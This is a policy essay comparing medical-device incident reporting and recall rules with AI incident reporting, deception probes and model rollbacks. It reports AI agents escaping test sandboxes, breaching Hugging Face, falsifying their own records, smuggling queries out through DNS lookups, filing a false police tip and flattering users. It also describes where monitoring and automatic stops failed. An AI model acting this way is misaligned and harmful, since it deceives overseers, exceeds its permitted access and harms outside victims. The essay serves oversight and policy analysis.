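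The customer may have its own copy of the session's text. If so, the developer has to ask for it, much as a device manufacturer has to ask a hospital for a faulty pump. The developer could send the customer the time of the alarm and ask it to examine the session and share either the text or its conclusion. A bank whose agent may have falsified a report has good reason to help, but a customer using the model to attack someone does not. When the developer suspects the customer itself of misuse, it therefore has to finish its check before it deletes its own copy of the text.

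## Deciding what must be reported, to whom and how soon

OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face breach more than five weeks after learning that its agents were responsible. Investigations often take that long, so a reporting law has to specify what a company must tell outsiders while it still knows very little. US device law does this by requiring companies to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone were it to happen again.

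FDA's guidance treats a malfunction as "likely" to cause death or serious injury, and therefore reportable, if the chance of either from a recurrence is more than remote. If an infusion pump runs too fast and a nurse notices in time to prevent harm, the manufacturer still has to report it, because the next patient may have no nurse nearby. Information that reasonably suggests a malfunction is enough to require a report, even if the manufacturer has not found the cause.

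Most of the reports FDA receives are made under this rule, and a law that covered only actual harm would not require them. Manufacturers sent the agency 4.4 million reports between September 2019 and December 2022. By BMJ Group's figures, 65% of them concerned malfunctions, 35% injuries and 0.3% deaths.

EU device law counts a near miss as a serious incident if it might have led to death or a serious decline in health. It also requires the trend reports described earlier when lesser incidents increase significantly. The manufacturer must specify in its surveillance plan, in advance, how it will decide whether an increase is statistically significant and what period it will examine. Otherwise it could look at the data first and then choose a test that shows no significant increase.

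The same requirement would suit a probe. The developer's plan would name the probe, its threshold, the reference period and the statistical test. If the developer raised the threshold until its 400 alarms fell to 50, it would depart from its written plan, and a regulator could ask why. The plan would also need rules for model updates, since the developer may have to replace the probe several times a year.

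| Event | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US: death, serious injury or reportable malfunction | Manufacturer to FDA | 30 days |
| US: any of these, if public health requires urgent action | Manufacturer to FDA | 5 working days |
| US: death | Hospital to FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| US: serious injury | Hospital to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| US: unexpected serious harm from a device in a clinical trial | Trial sponsor to FDA | 10 working days |
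| EU: serious threat to public health | Manufacturer to the national regulator | 2 days |
| EU: death or unexpected serious decline in health | Manufacturer to the national regulator | 10 days |
| EU: other serious incident | Manufacturer to the national regulator | 15 days |
| EU: significant rise in lesser incidents | Manufacturer to the national regulator | No fixed number of days |

US law has no separate trend report, but its rule on five-day reports covers cases where a manufacturer learns from a trend analysis that it has to act urgently.

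### The AI rules in late 2026

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report them to national authorities. Article 73 has little practical effect yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

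Both duties depend on how the Act defines a serious incident. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, also covered incidents that "might have led" to such harm, as device law does. The final text dropped those words, so it excludes near misses.

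Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which adds deadlines to Article 55. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists these deadlines and notes that a first report may be incomplete, as long as the developer records what it does not yet know.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit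 it, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Catastrophic here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

No federal law clearly requires developers to report when a model breaks out of a test, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The White House began building a reporting process in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department site instead of a practice copy. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the administration's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and days later it told a senior defence official, Emil Michael, to design a way for them to do so. The next day the standards agency NIST, the National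 Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing (Hoefer, 2026).

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | In force; AI Office able to enforce since August | Serious incident involving a powerful general-purpose model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office |
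| AI Act, Article 73 | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | National authority |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police |
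| New York, RAISE Act | From the start of 2027 | Same definition as California | 72 hours | State; a new office, DIGIT, monitors incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Same definition as California | 72 hours | State agency |
| Federal practices | Voluntary | Loss of control over an agent, or a near miss | "Immediately", according to the White House | NIST, NSA and CISA |

In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach. Fischer and Presta still described the definition as narrow at the end of November, so the legislature has apparently not widened it.

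### A single alarm and a rising alarm rate

This section considers three cases: one alarm from the deception probe, a confirmed rise from 50 to 400 alarms per million sessions with no known harm, and the Hugging Face breach. The second case assumes the developer has already ruled out changes in its users and in the probe as the cause. The medical device rules do not apply to language models, but they can serve as a comparison.

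| Rule | One alarm | Confirmed rise, no known harm | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device rule | No | Only if the behaviour behind it could kill or seriously injure someone | Arguable |
| EU device rules | No | Yes, if the alarms count as incidents and affect the balance of benefit and risk | Arguable |
| AI Act, Article 55 | No | No | OpenAI reported it; lawyers disagree about whether it had to |
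| AI Act, Article 73 | No | No | No, since the agents were not a high-risk system |
| SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws from 2027 | No | Almost certainly not | California says no |
| Federal practices (voluntary) | No | Perhaps, as a near miss | Yes |

No one should have to report individual alarms that have not been checked. On ordinary coding traffic, Reflection AI's probe at its looser setting would raise about 5,700 alarms per million sessions, of which about one in 60 would be true. If every alarm had to be reported, a developer with a million sessions a week would send a regulator nearly 300,000 reports a year. Seven developers of that size would together send about as many reports as the two million that FDA receives on devices each year, and nearly all of the developers' reports would be false.

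The confirmed rise is harder to dismiss, yet none of the AI laws requires a report of it. SB 53's deception category covers only deception of the developer, so it excludes a model that falsely tells a customer it has tested code. Under the EU code, a developer that reports a serious incident must include related patterns from its monitoring, such as "individual or aggregate data on near misses". The AI Office would therefore learn about the 400 alarms only after a serious incident. The EU's device rule on trends is meant to alert regulators to such patterns earlier, and it is the device duty most needed for internal monitoring.

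The medical device rule on trend reports could not be copied word for word, because a trend report counts incidents and an alarm is only a reading from a monitor. One solution is to require a report when the alarm rate has crossed the limit set in the plan and a check of sampled sessions has found that the behaviour is real. If staff read the sessions and still can't tell whether it is real, as with the 400 alarms, the developer could report the rise as unexplained.

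### The Hugging Face breach

California officials have said the breach was not reportable. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. His office later said that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributed this result to the law's exclusion of the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because it covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment. They think the phrase about catastrophic risk is a bigger obstacle, because the breach caused limited financial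 damage and no injuries.

In July, there was no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report, published 16 days after the hearing, described agents deliberately putting false entries in their own records. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived their developer, although the catastrophic-risk requirement could still exclude the breach.

Arnold and Llerena also object that the law's reporting requirement is circular. A company must report only after it has established deception and increased catastrophic risk, but establishing them often requires the investigation that the report is supposed to start. The device standard avoids most of this problem by requiring only a reasonable suspicion. It would not settle the Hugging Face case, however, because it covers death and injury, while the agents took code and, according to Xinhua's *California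 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), gained access to five customer datasets. A version of the device rule for AI would need a longer list of harms.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the breach, since it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

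The Act also exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption excludes real-world testing, which leaves it unclear whether the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems. OpenAI would have had difficulty relying on the exemption for all its agents, because some used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. Device law has no comparable gap, because the sponsor of a clinical trial has its own duty to report.

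OpenAI's other incidents show how much reporting depends on the company's own reading of the law. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report with the AI Office about its agents' activity on RubyGems, a public software registry, or about their use of a German-language website as a message board. Independent researchers uncovered the RubyGems case and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had done harmless tasks.

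The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. That report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), treats the inquiries as the first test of the Act's limits.

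The federal practices fit the breach best, but they are voluntary, so a company that ignores them breaks no law. By Hoefer's account, a control incident happens when an agent undermines its operator's limits by doing something significant that nobody told it to do. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, and nobody has to prove deception or catastrophic risk. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Under these definitions, the message board that OpenAI's staff found in June, about two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, would probably have been reportable.

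### How late reports arrive

A deadline does not guarantee prompt reports. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, compared the date on which each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date on which FDA received the report:

| Time from notice to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
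| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports, or 13.5%, were definitely late, and two-thirds of those were more than six months old when FDA received them. The figure in BMJ Group's announcement, over 1.2 million or 29%, is higher because it includes the reports without valid dates, some of which were presumably on time. Manufacturers were late with at least 7% of reports about deaths, 13% of those about injuries and 14% of those about malfunctions, the near misses that could have served as warnings.

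Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. That makes the problem easier to fix, because an inspector could start with those three manufacturers. AI development is also concentrated in a few companies, so one company that reports late could delay much of the information a regulator needs.

The study measures delay from when the manufacturer learns of the event, as the legal deadline does, so it cannot identify companies that are slow to notice events. This limitation matters more for AI. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's Claude models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police during testing. By Hoefer's account, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, nearly all of it before detection. If SB 53's 15-day deadline had applied, Anthropic would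 probably have met it or come close.

A reporting law should therefore require developers to state when an event happened, when they detected it and when they reported it. Device manufacturers often cannot say when an event happened, but an AI developer's servers record the time of every session. A regulator could then see whether detection took an hour or two months. Better monitoring, including probes, could shorten the time to detection, while a stricter deadline affects only the time between detection and reporting.

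The second interval can also be long. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before its investigation finished. Google took nearly two months to disclose publicly that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. If companies sent a short first notice and a full report later, as the EU code allows, an unfinished investigation would no longer be an excuse for delay.

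Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 publicly known AI incidents from 2020 to 2026. They found no evidence of a report under Article 73 in 82.9% of the incidents to which they considered it relevant. The duty did not yet apply, and a confidential report would leave no public trace, so this figure is not a rate of lawbreaking. They also found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%). This share is probably too low, as they recognise, because companies can fix problems they find themselves without telling anyone.

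### Near misses and the incentive not to look

GovAI's policy brief on incident reporting recommends that mandatory reports cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It says the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators and disclosures by the companies involved. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

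The usual objection, that an agency would receive too many trivial reports, is a good argument against requiring companies to report alarms but a weak one against requiring them to report confirmed near misses. OpenAI told California investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. One official could read 80 reports. If customers' use of the models and a broader definition raised the number tenfold, the agency would still receive about three reports per working day from that company.

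A more serious problem is that requiring companies to report what they discover gives them a reason to discover less. For example, a developer that doesn't use a deception probe has no deception alarms to report. Arnold and Llerena describe the same incentive in laws that require companies to report only what their risk assessments find, without saying how thorough those assessments must be. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, say that the RAISE Act gives some of those involved a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports easier to file.

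A company's disclosures can also be used against it in court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In the complaint, he cites the company's admission of more than 80 losses of control as evidence of danger and, according to Xinhua, contrasts this number with the 27 incidents OpenAI had disclosed publicly. He also accuses the company of withholding details. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports since the breach (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Another developer's lawyers could conclude from this case that it is safer not to count such incidents.

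GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reports. In American aviation, for example, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, would protect developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in instalments for as long as they participate in good faith.

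It is hard to decide how much a safe harbour should protect. If it covered the conduct as well as the report, a developer could run a reckless test, report the result and escape the consequences, and Hugging Face would have no claim for its losses. A narrower version would stop regulators from using a prompt and honest report as evidence for a penalty, but victims could still sue and the state could still prove its case from other records. That may be too little protection to satisfy a cautious lawyer. GovAI's preference for a pilot makes sense because developers' response is hard to predict.

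A safe harbour also does not make companies look for failures, so the law would have to require a minimum of monitoring. It could require large developers to report every quarter which failures they monitor for, what share of sessions the monitors covered and how many planted test cases the monitors caught. A developer that reported no near misses would then have to show that it could have found some. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for similar reasons and would let companies combine and anonymise the less serious cases. Alarm rates would also belong in these reports.

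### Who should receive the reports

In most of the recent cases, the people affected needed to know first. With earlier warning, Hugging Face could have replaced its stolen credentials sooner, and the Philadelphia police could have discarded the false tip. None of the AI laws compared here sets a deadline for telling an outside organisation that a model has broken into its systems. Device law has a partial equivalent, since hospitals must inform the manufacturer as well as FDA. For AI, the warning would mostly have to go the other way, from the developer to the victim, and the developer should send it without waiting for a decision on whether the incident meets a legal threshold.

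Reports to a government are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them. SB 53 reports go to an emergency office, not to the public, whereas anyone can search FDA's device reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that some state laws restrict agencies from passing on what they learn about a company's internal use of its models, although the federal government is better placed to judge a threat to national security. According to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the emergency office's first annual report to the legislature on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027. If the Hugging Face breach was below the threshold, that report may contain very little.

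The developer of an open-weight model usually can't report incidents because it never sees them. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to extend to everyone who supplies or runs an AI system. This would give deployers a role like hospitals, which must report deaths and serious injuries but not near misses. A company running its own copy of a model could at least report a confirmed harm to the regulator and the model's developer, and the developer could then warn others who use the same weights.

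## Correcting or withdrawing a model, and who can order it

Reporting a fault protects people only if someone then repairs the product or takes it out of use. US device law calls either action a recall. The manufacturer can correct a device where it is, for example by installing new software on a hospital's infusion pump, or remove it. Corrections also include new instructions, inspections and closer monitoring of patients, so a recalled device can stay in use for years.

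### How a device recall works

FDA's recall regulations require a health hazard evaluation. A committee of the agency's scientists considers whether the fault has already injured anyone, which patients are most at risk, how serious the harm would be and how likely it is. FDA then assigns the recall to one of three classes. The examples in this table are invented:

| Class | FDA's test | Infusion pump | Possible counterpart for a model |
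|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Pump can deliver a fatal dose | Agent attacks a hospital's computers when it gets stuck on a task |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Pump sometimes stops and sounds an alarm | Model falsely says it has tested code |
| III | Harm unlikely | Label shows the wrong product name | Model gives the wrong name for its own version |

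A recall's class indicates how dangerous the problem is but does not determine the remedy. A software update may be enough for a Class I recall, while a Class III recall may involve returning every unit.

Manufacturers start nearly all recalls themselves, often before the FDA has classified them. To check that a recall worked, they also have to ask hospitals whether they received the notice and acted on it. Depending on the danger, a manufacturer may contact every customer or a sample as small as 2%.

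FDA can order a recall if it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death. It first orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The company can ask for a hearing before FDA extends the order to a recall. FDA cannot make the company take devices back from individual patients, or from hospitals if removing them would be more dangerous than leaving them there. The agency rarely uses this power, but manufacturers may act sooner because they know it exists.

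### Why two leads were recalled and a third was not

Manufacturers have a lot of discretion over recalls, as two cases involving defibrillator leads show. Medtronic recalled its Sprint Fidelis lead in 2007, and St. Jude Medical (now part of Abbott) later recalled its Riata leads. FDA put both recalls in Class I. Most patients kept their leads because removal surgery can be fatal, so the recalls mainly stopped new implants and led to closer monitoring of existing ones.

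*Remarkably high and accelerating failure rate* reports that Biotronik never recalled its Linox leads or issued a safety notice about them. Of 3,993 leads followed at four Dutch hospitals, 422 (10.6%) failed, and 85 patients received unnecessary shocks.

| Lead | Yearly failure rate | When failures accelerated | Recalled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint Fidelis | 4.8% | After about 4 years | Yes |
| Riata | 4.9% | After about 4 years | Yes |
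| Linox | 1.3%, later 5.3% | After 11 years | No |
| LinoxSmart, a later version | 1.3%, later 5.1% | After 8.7 years | No |

Doctors generally accept a failure rate of 0.5% a year, so even the early Linox rate was more than twice that. But the steep rise came late. The original Linox went on sale in 2006, and by the time the oldest leads reached 11 years, Biotronik was introducing a redesigned lead.

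The company also reported that 3.0% of Linox leads had failed after five years, while the Dutch hospitals found 5.4% for the original version and 6.0% for LinoxSmart. Manufacturers mostly count leads that doctors send back, and doctors send back few of the leads that fail. Manufacturers also tend to count leads in patients who have died as still working, which lowers the rate further.

The Dutch researchers suggest that the lack of a recall may also be because Linox leads failed in several ways, so no single defect stood out. Biotronik's laboratory found signs of severe mechanical stress in 44 of the 49 leads it examined, but the signs appeared at four different places along the lead. A rule that required a manufacturer to identify the cause before acting would favour a product that fails in many ways over one with a single obvious flaw.

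The case for a recall also depends on which harm is counted. Koike, Shoda and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of fracture‐prone implantable cardioverter defibrillator leads on long‐term patient mortality*, compared 182 patients in Tokyo who had Linox or withdrawn leads with 263 who had other leads. The lead failed in 15% of the first group and 2% of the second, yet about a third of the patients in each group died, and no death resulted from a failed lead. The deaths alone would give little reason for a recall, but the shocks and repeat operations would give a strong one. The study is too small to rule out a moderate effect on deaths, since its margin of error allows a risk up to 31% higher.

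A developer has similar discretion. The company with the 400 alarms could say that it has not found the cause, that its own count of confirmed cases is low, or that nobody has died. To limit this discretion, it could decide before release which behaviours, at what rates, would lead to each kind of action, and publish that list.

### Five steps, from one session to the whole model

A developer that hosts its own model can correct it far more easily than a manufacturer can correct an implanted lead. Ansari describes commercial services that can already slow a customer's access, suspend the customer, retire a model version after giving notice, or, in a catastrophe, shut down the whole service.

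The table orders the main options by how many people they affect. The speeds are rough estimates, except the one for restoring an earlier version, which is based on a real case.

| Step | How fast it acts | Who loses service | Evidence that should suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a session | Within a few tokens | One user | For severe harm, an alarm that a second reviewer has upheld; for lesser harm, a better than even chance that the alarm is true |
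| Send requests to a weaker model | From the next request | Users with one kind of request, who get worse answers | For one session, a single alarm; for a whole kind of request, a confirmed pattern |
| Disable a tool | Minutes | Everyone whose work needs the tool | One confirmed near miss involving the tool |
| Restore an earlier version | Hours to a day | All users lose the new version's improvements | A rise confined to the new version, plus sessions in which people have confirmed the behaviour |
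| Withdraw the model | Minutes in an emergency, otherwise months | Everyone who relies on it | Probable severe harm that the other steps cannot prevent |

Switching an individual user to a less capable model is less disruptive than ending their session, so a developer can do it on weaker evidence. Anthropic took this approach when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, with safeguards that pass some requests to a less capable model. The approach is useful against misuse, because a less capable model gives an attacker less help. It is less useful when a model conceals its mistakes, since that could happen in any kind of session and the developer would not know which ones to redirect.

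Disabling a tool limits what an agent can do outside the conversation. An agent without web access can't file a false police tip, but it can still tell the user it has tested code when it hasn't.

How long the developer can spend gathering evidence depends on how serious the harm is. At a million sessions a week, the rise from 50 to 400 alarms per million means about two additional alarms an hour. If every alarm were correct, a rollback that took a day would let through about 50 additional false answers. When the false answers are claims about testing code, the developer can take a few hours to read sessions before deciding. But if the alarms came from agents attacking hospitals, even one more session could do serious harm, and the developer should disable the agents' network access while it investigates.

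Restoring an earlier version works only if the developer has kept that version ready to run, together with the probe that fits it. The earlier version may also have a security flaw that the update fixed, and deployers may have rewritten their instructions to suit the newer version. Withdrawing a model can do more harm than the fault, a problem that US law recognises for hospital devices. A hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' records needs a replacement before the developer switches the model off, unless the summaries are dangerous.

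Afterwards, the developer has to check that the correction worked. It should confirm that every server runs the restored version, including those of cloud companies that resell the model. Alarms should then return to the old rate of about 7 for one day's traffic, compared with about 57 if nothing has changed. The number may fall only because the probe fits the older model better, so people should also read some new sessions and look for the behaviour itself.

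### What developers have stopped so far

The closest thing to a recall of a widely used language model is the April 2025 rollback of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update on 25 April, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything they wrote. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the flattery quickly, then began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

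In medical device terms, OpenAI made a correction and then a removal. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery, and its trials with users had gone well. The complaints that led to the rollback were a form of passive surveillance.

Most of the stoppages in 2026 affected models in training or internal use, so they were closer to halting a clinical trial than to recalling a device. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company had paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI used those failures to design new tests.

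After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restarted them one by one. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the breach and to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The largest planned run was still on hold when the company published this account on 18 August.

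Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. In October, after finding the visa applications, the false police tip and other unintended actions, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, not just the few that had gone wrong, as it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

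OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October began with a much smaller incident than the Hugging Face breach. By OpenAI's account, an agent in training had to work out who had written some blog posts without using the live internet. It found that its closed environment still allowed DNS lookups, the requests computers make to find a website's address. The agent hid questions in these lookups so that a public chatbot would answer them. It first asked for the capital of France to check that the route worked.

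Monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes. An automatic stop should have followed but did not, and staff were unsure whether to pause the work. They shut the run down by hand two and a half hours later. They then found that the monitoring had missed earlier attempts to use DNS this way, and that the tool for detecting unusual DNS traffic did not cover this training environment.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models while it added safeguards. It also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

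OpenAI published the resulting safeguards on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training now runs without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds, according to a Japanese-language article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The halt system is probably Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads that is listed among the November announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* page.

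A 35-second halt would have made little difference in September, because most of the two and a half hours passed before anyone gave the order. The automatic stop addresses that delay more directly, if it runs this time.

| Case | What prompted it | Known role of internal readings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | Users' complaints | None |
| OpenAI's pause in access, July 2026 | Failures during staff use | None |
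| OpenAI's training pause, announced August 2026 | Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | None; ordinary security tools detected the breach |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer 2026 | Two incidents with its models | None |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Agent's route to the internet | Possible, but unconfirmed |
| Anthropic's internet cut-off, October 2026 | Unintended actions on real websites | None |

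The September case is the only one in which a probe may have raised the first alarm. Since August, OpenAI had required its layered monitoring, which starts with probes, for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the September run fell under that rule, a probe would have scored every token the agent produced. But the published details do not identify which stage raised the alarm, and the later stages read the agent's actions and written reasoning. So there is still no confirmed case of a developer stopping or withdrawing a model because of a reading of its internals.

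### Automatic action and the developer's judgement

Only automatic action is fast enough to work within a single session, but it also acts on every false alarm. In the earlier coding example, Reflection AI's probe at its looser setting would stop about 56,000 harmless sessions to catch 941 harmful ones. A developer could more easily accept transferring that many sessions to a weaker model than interrupting them.

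Changing a whole model automatically would be riskier. If 300 extra alarms were enough to restore last month's version, one customer repeating a role-play task could trigger the change for everybody, and an attacker could do it on purpose. The Lead Integrity Alert is a better pattern, because the defibrillator makes a small, reversible change to its own settings and a doctor decides whether to operate. A developer could let software stop a session, redirect a request or cut one agent's network access, and leave wider changes to people.

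Those people need the authority to act. A clinician outside the manufacturer can reprogram the defibrillator, but a developer cannot safely give outsiders a switch for its servers. The nearest equivalent is a named member of staff on each shift who can stop a run without permission from the team that owns it. The confusion in September suggests that OpenAI either had not given anyone clear authority to stop the run or had not rehearsed using it. It could test both by occasionally staging a false incident and measuring how long staff take to stop the run.

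Developers should make most of the wider decisions themselves, because they have the sessions, the weights and the technical staff. But OpenAI let its July tests continue after the June alert, and Biotronik kept selling Linox leads despite several worrying hospital studies. Stopping a product hurts the company, while much of the harm from continuing falls on other people.

### When a government can intervene

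The EU already has a power close to the FDA's. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

No US agency appears to have comparable power over language models. The White House's task force said in October that developers must quickly remedy any harm their models cause, and the voluntary federal guidance that followed asks them to strengthen controls before restarting a system, as Hoefer reports. A court could order changes at OpenAI if California wins its lawsuit, but that could take years.

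The two leading American developers have proposed different solutions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should be able to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

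The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares Anthropic's plan to aviation regulation, because the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Under OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, the evaluator could not block a deployment. The institute adds that most of what OpenAI's plan needs, including defined thresholds and organisations able to assess models, does not exist yet. OpenAI has since moved somewhat towards stricter control. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

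Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law for the largest developers that would require risk assessments, outside tests and on-site evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training runs. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposed a general pause but announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

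David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves and shut out smaller rivals. Part of this worry is reasonable. Staff on call at night and evaluators on site cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one. The computing power needed for monitoring, by contrast, grows with use. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much as the model use it checks. The companies that propose the rules also know better than anyone which thresholds their own models would pass.

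The objection is much stronger against requiring permission to train than against a power to order recalls. A company that must wait for approval before training can lose months even if its model is safe, whereas a recall order affects only a company whose product has shown a serious fault. A law could also exempt small developers from costly advance requirements but not from recall. Relying on recall alone would not satisfy Amodei, who worries mainly about what a model might do before release. The Hugging Face breach, which happened during internal testing, supports his concern.

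Governments would usually be too slow to make the first decision. They learned of the Hugging Face breach only after the agents had finished, and California would have had no mandatory report to base an order on. Their power to order a correction or withdrawal is useful when a developer refuses to act, acts too narrowly, or restarts too early. FDA's sequence would transfer well to models. The regulator would first order a limit on use, such as no network access for agents, then hold a hearing within days, and only then decide on withdrawal. The regulator would need technical staff who can judge whether a limit is enough, and it should consider how an order would affect hospitals and other deployers that depend on the model.

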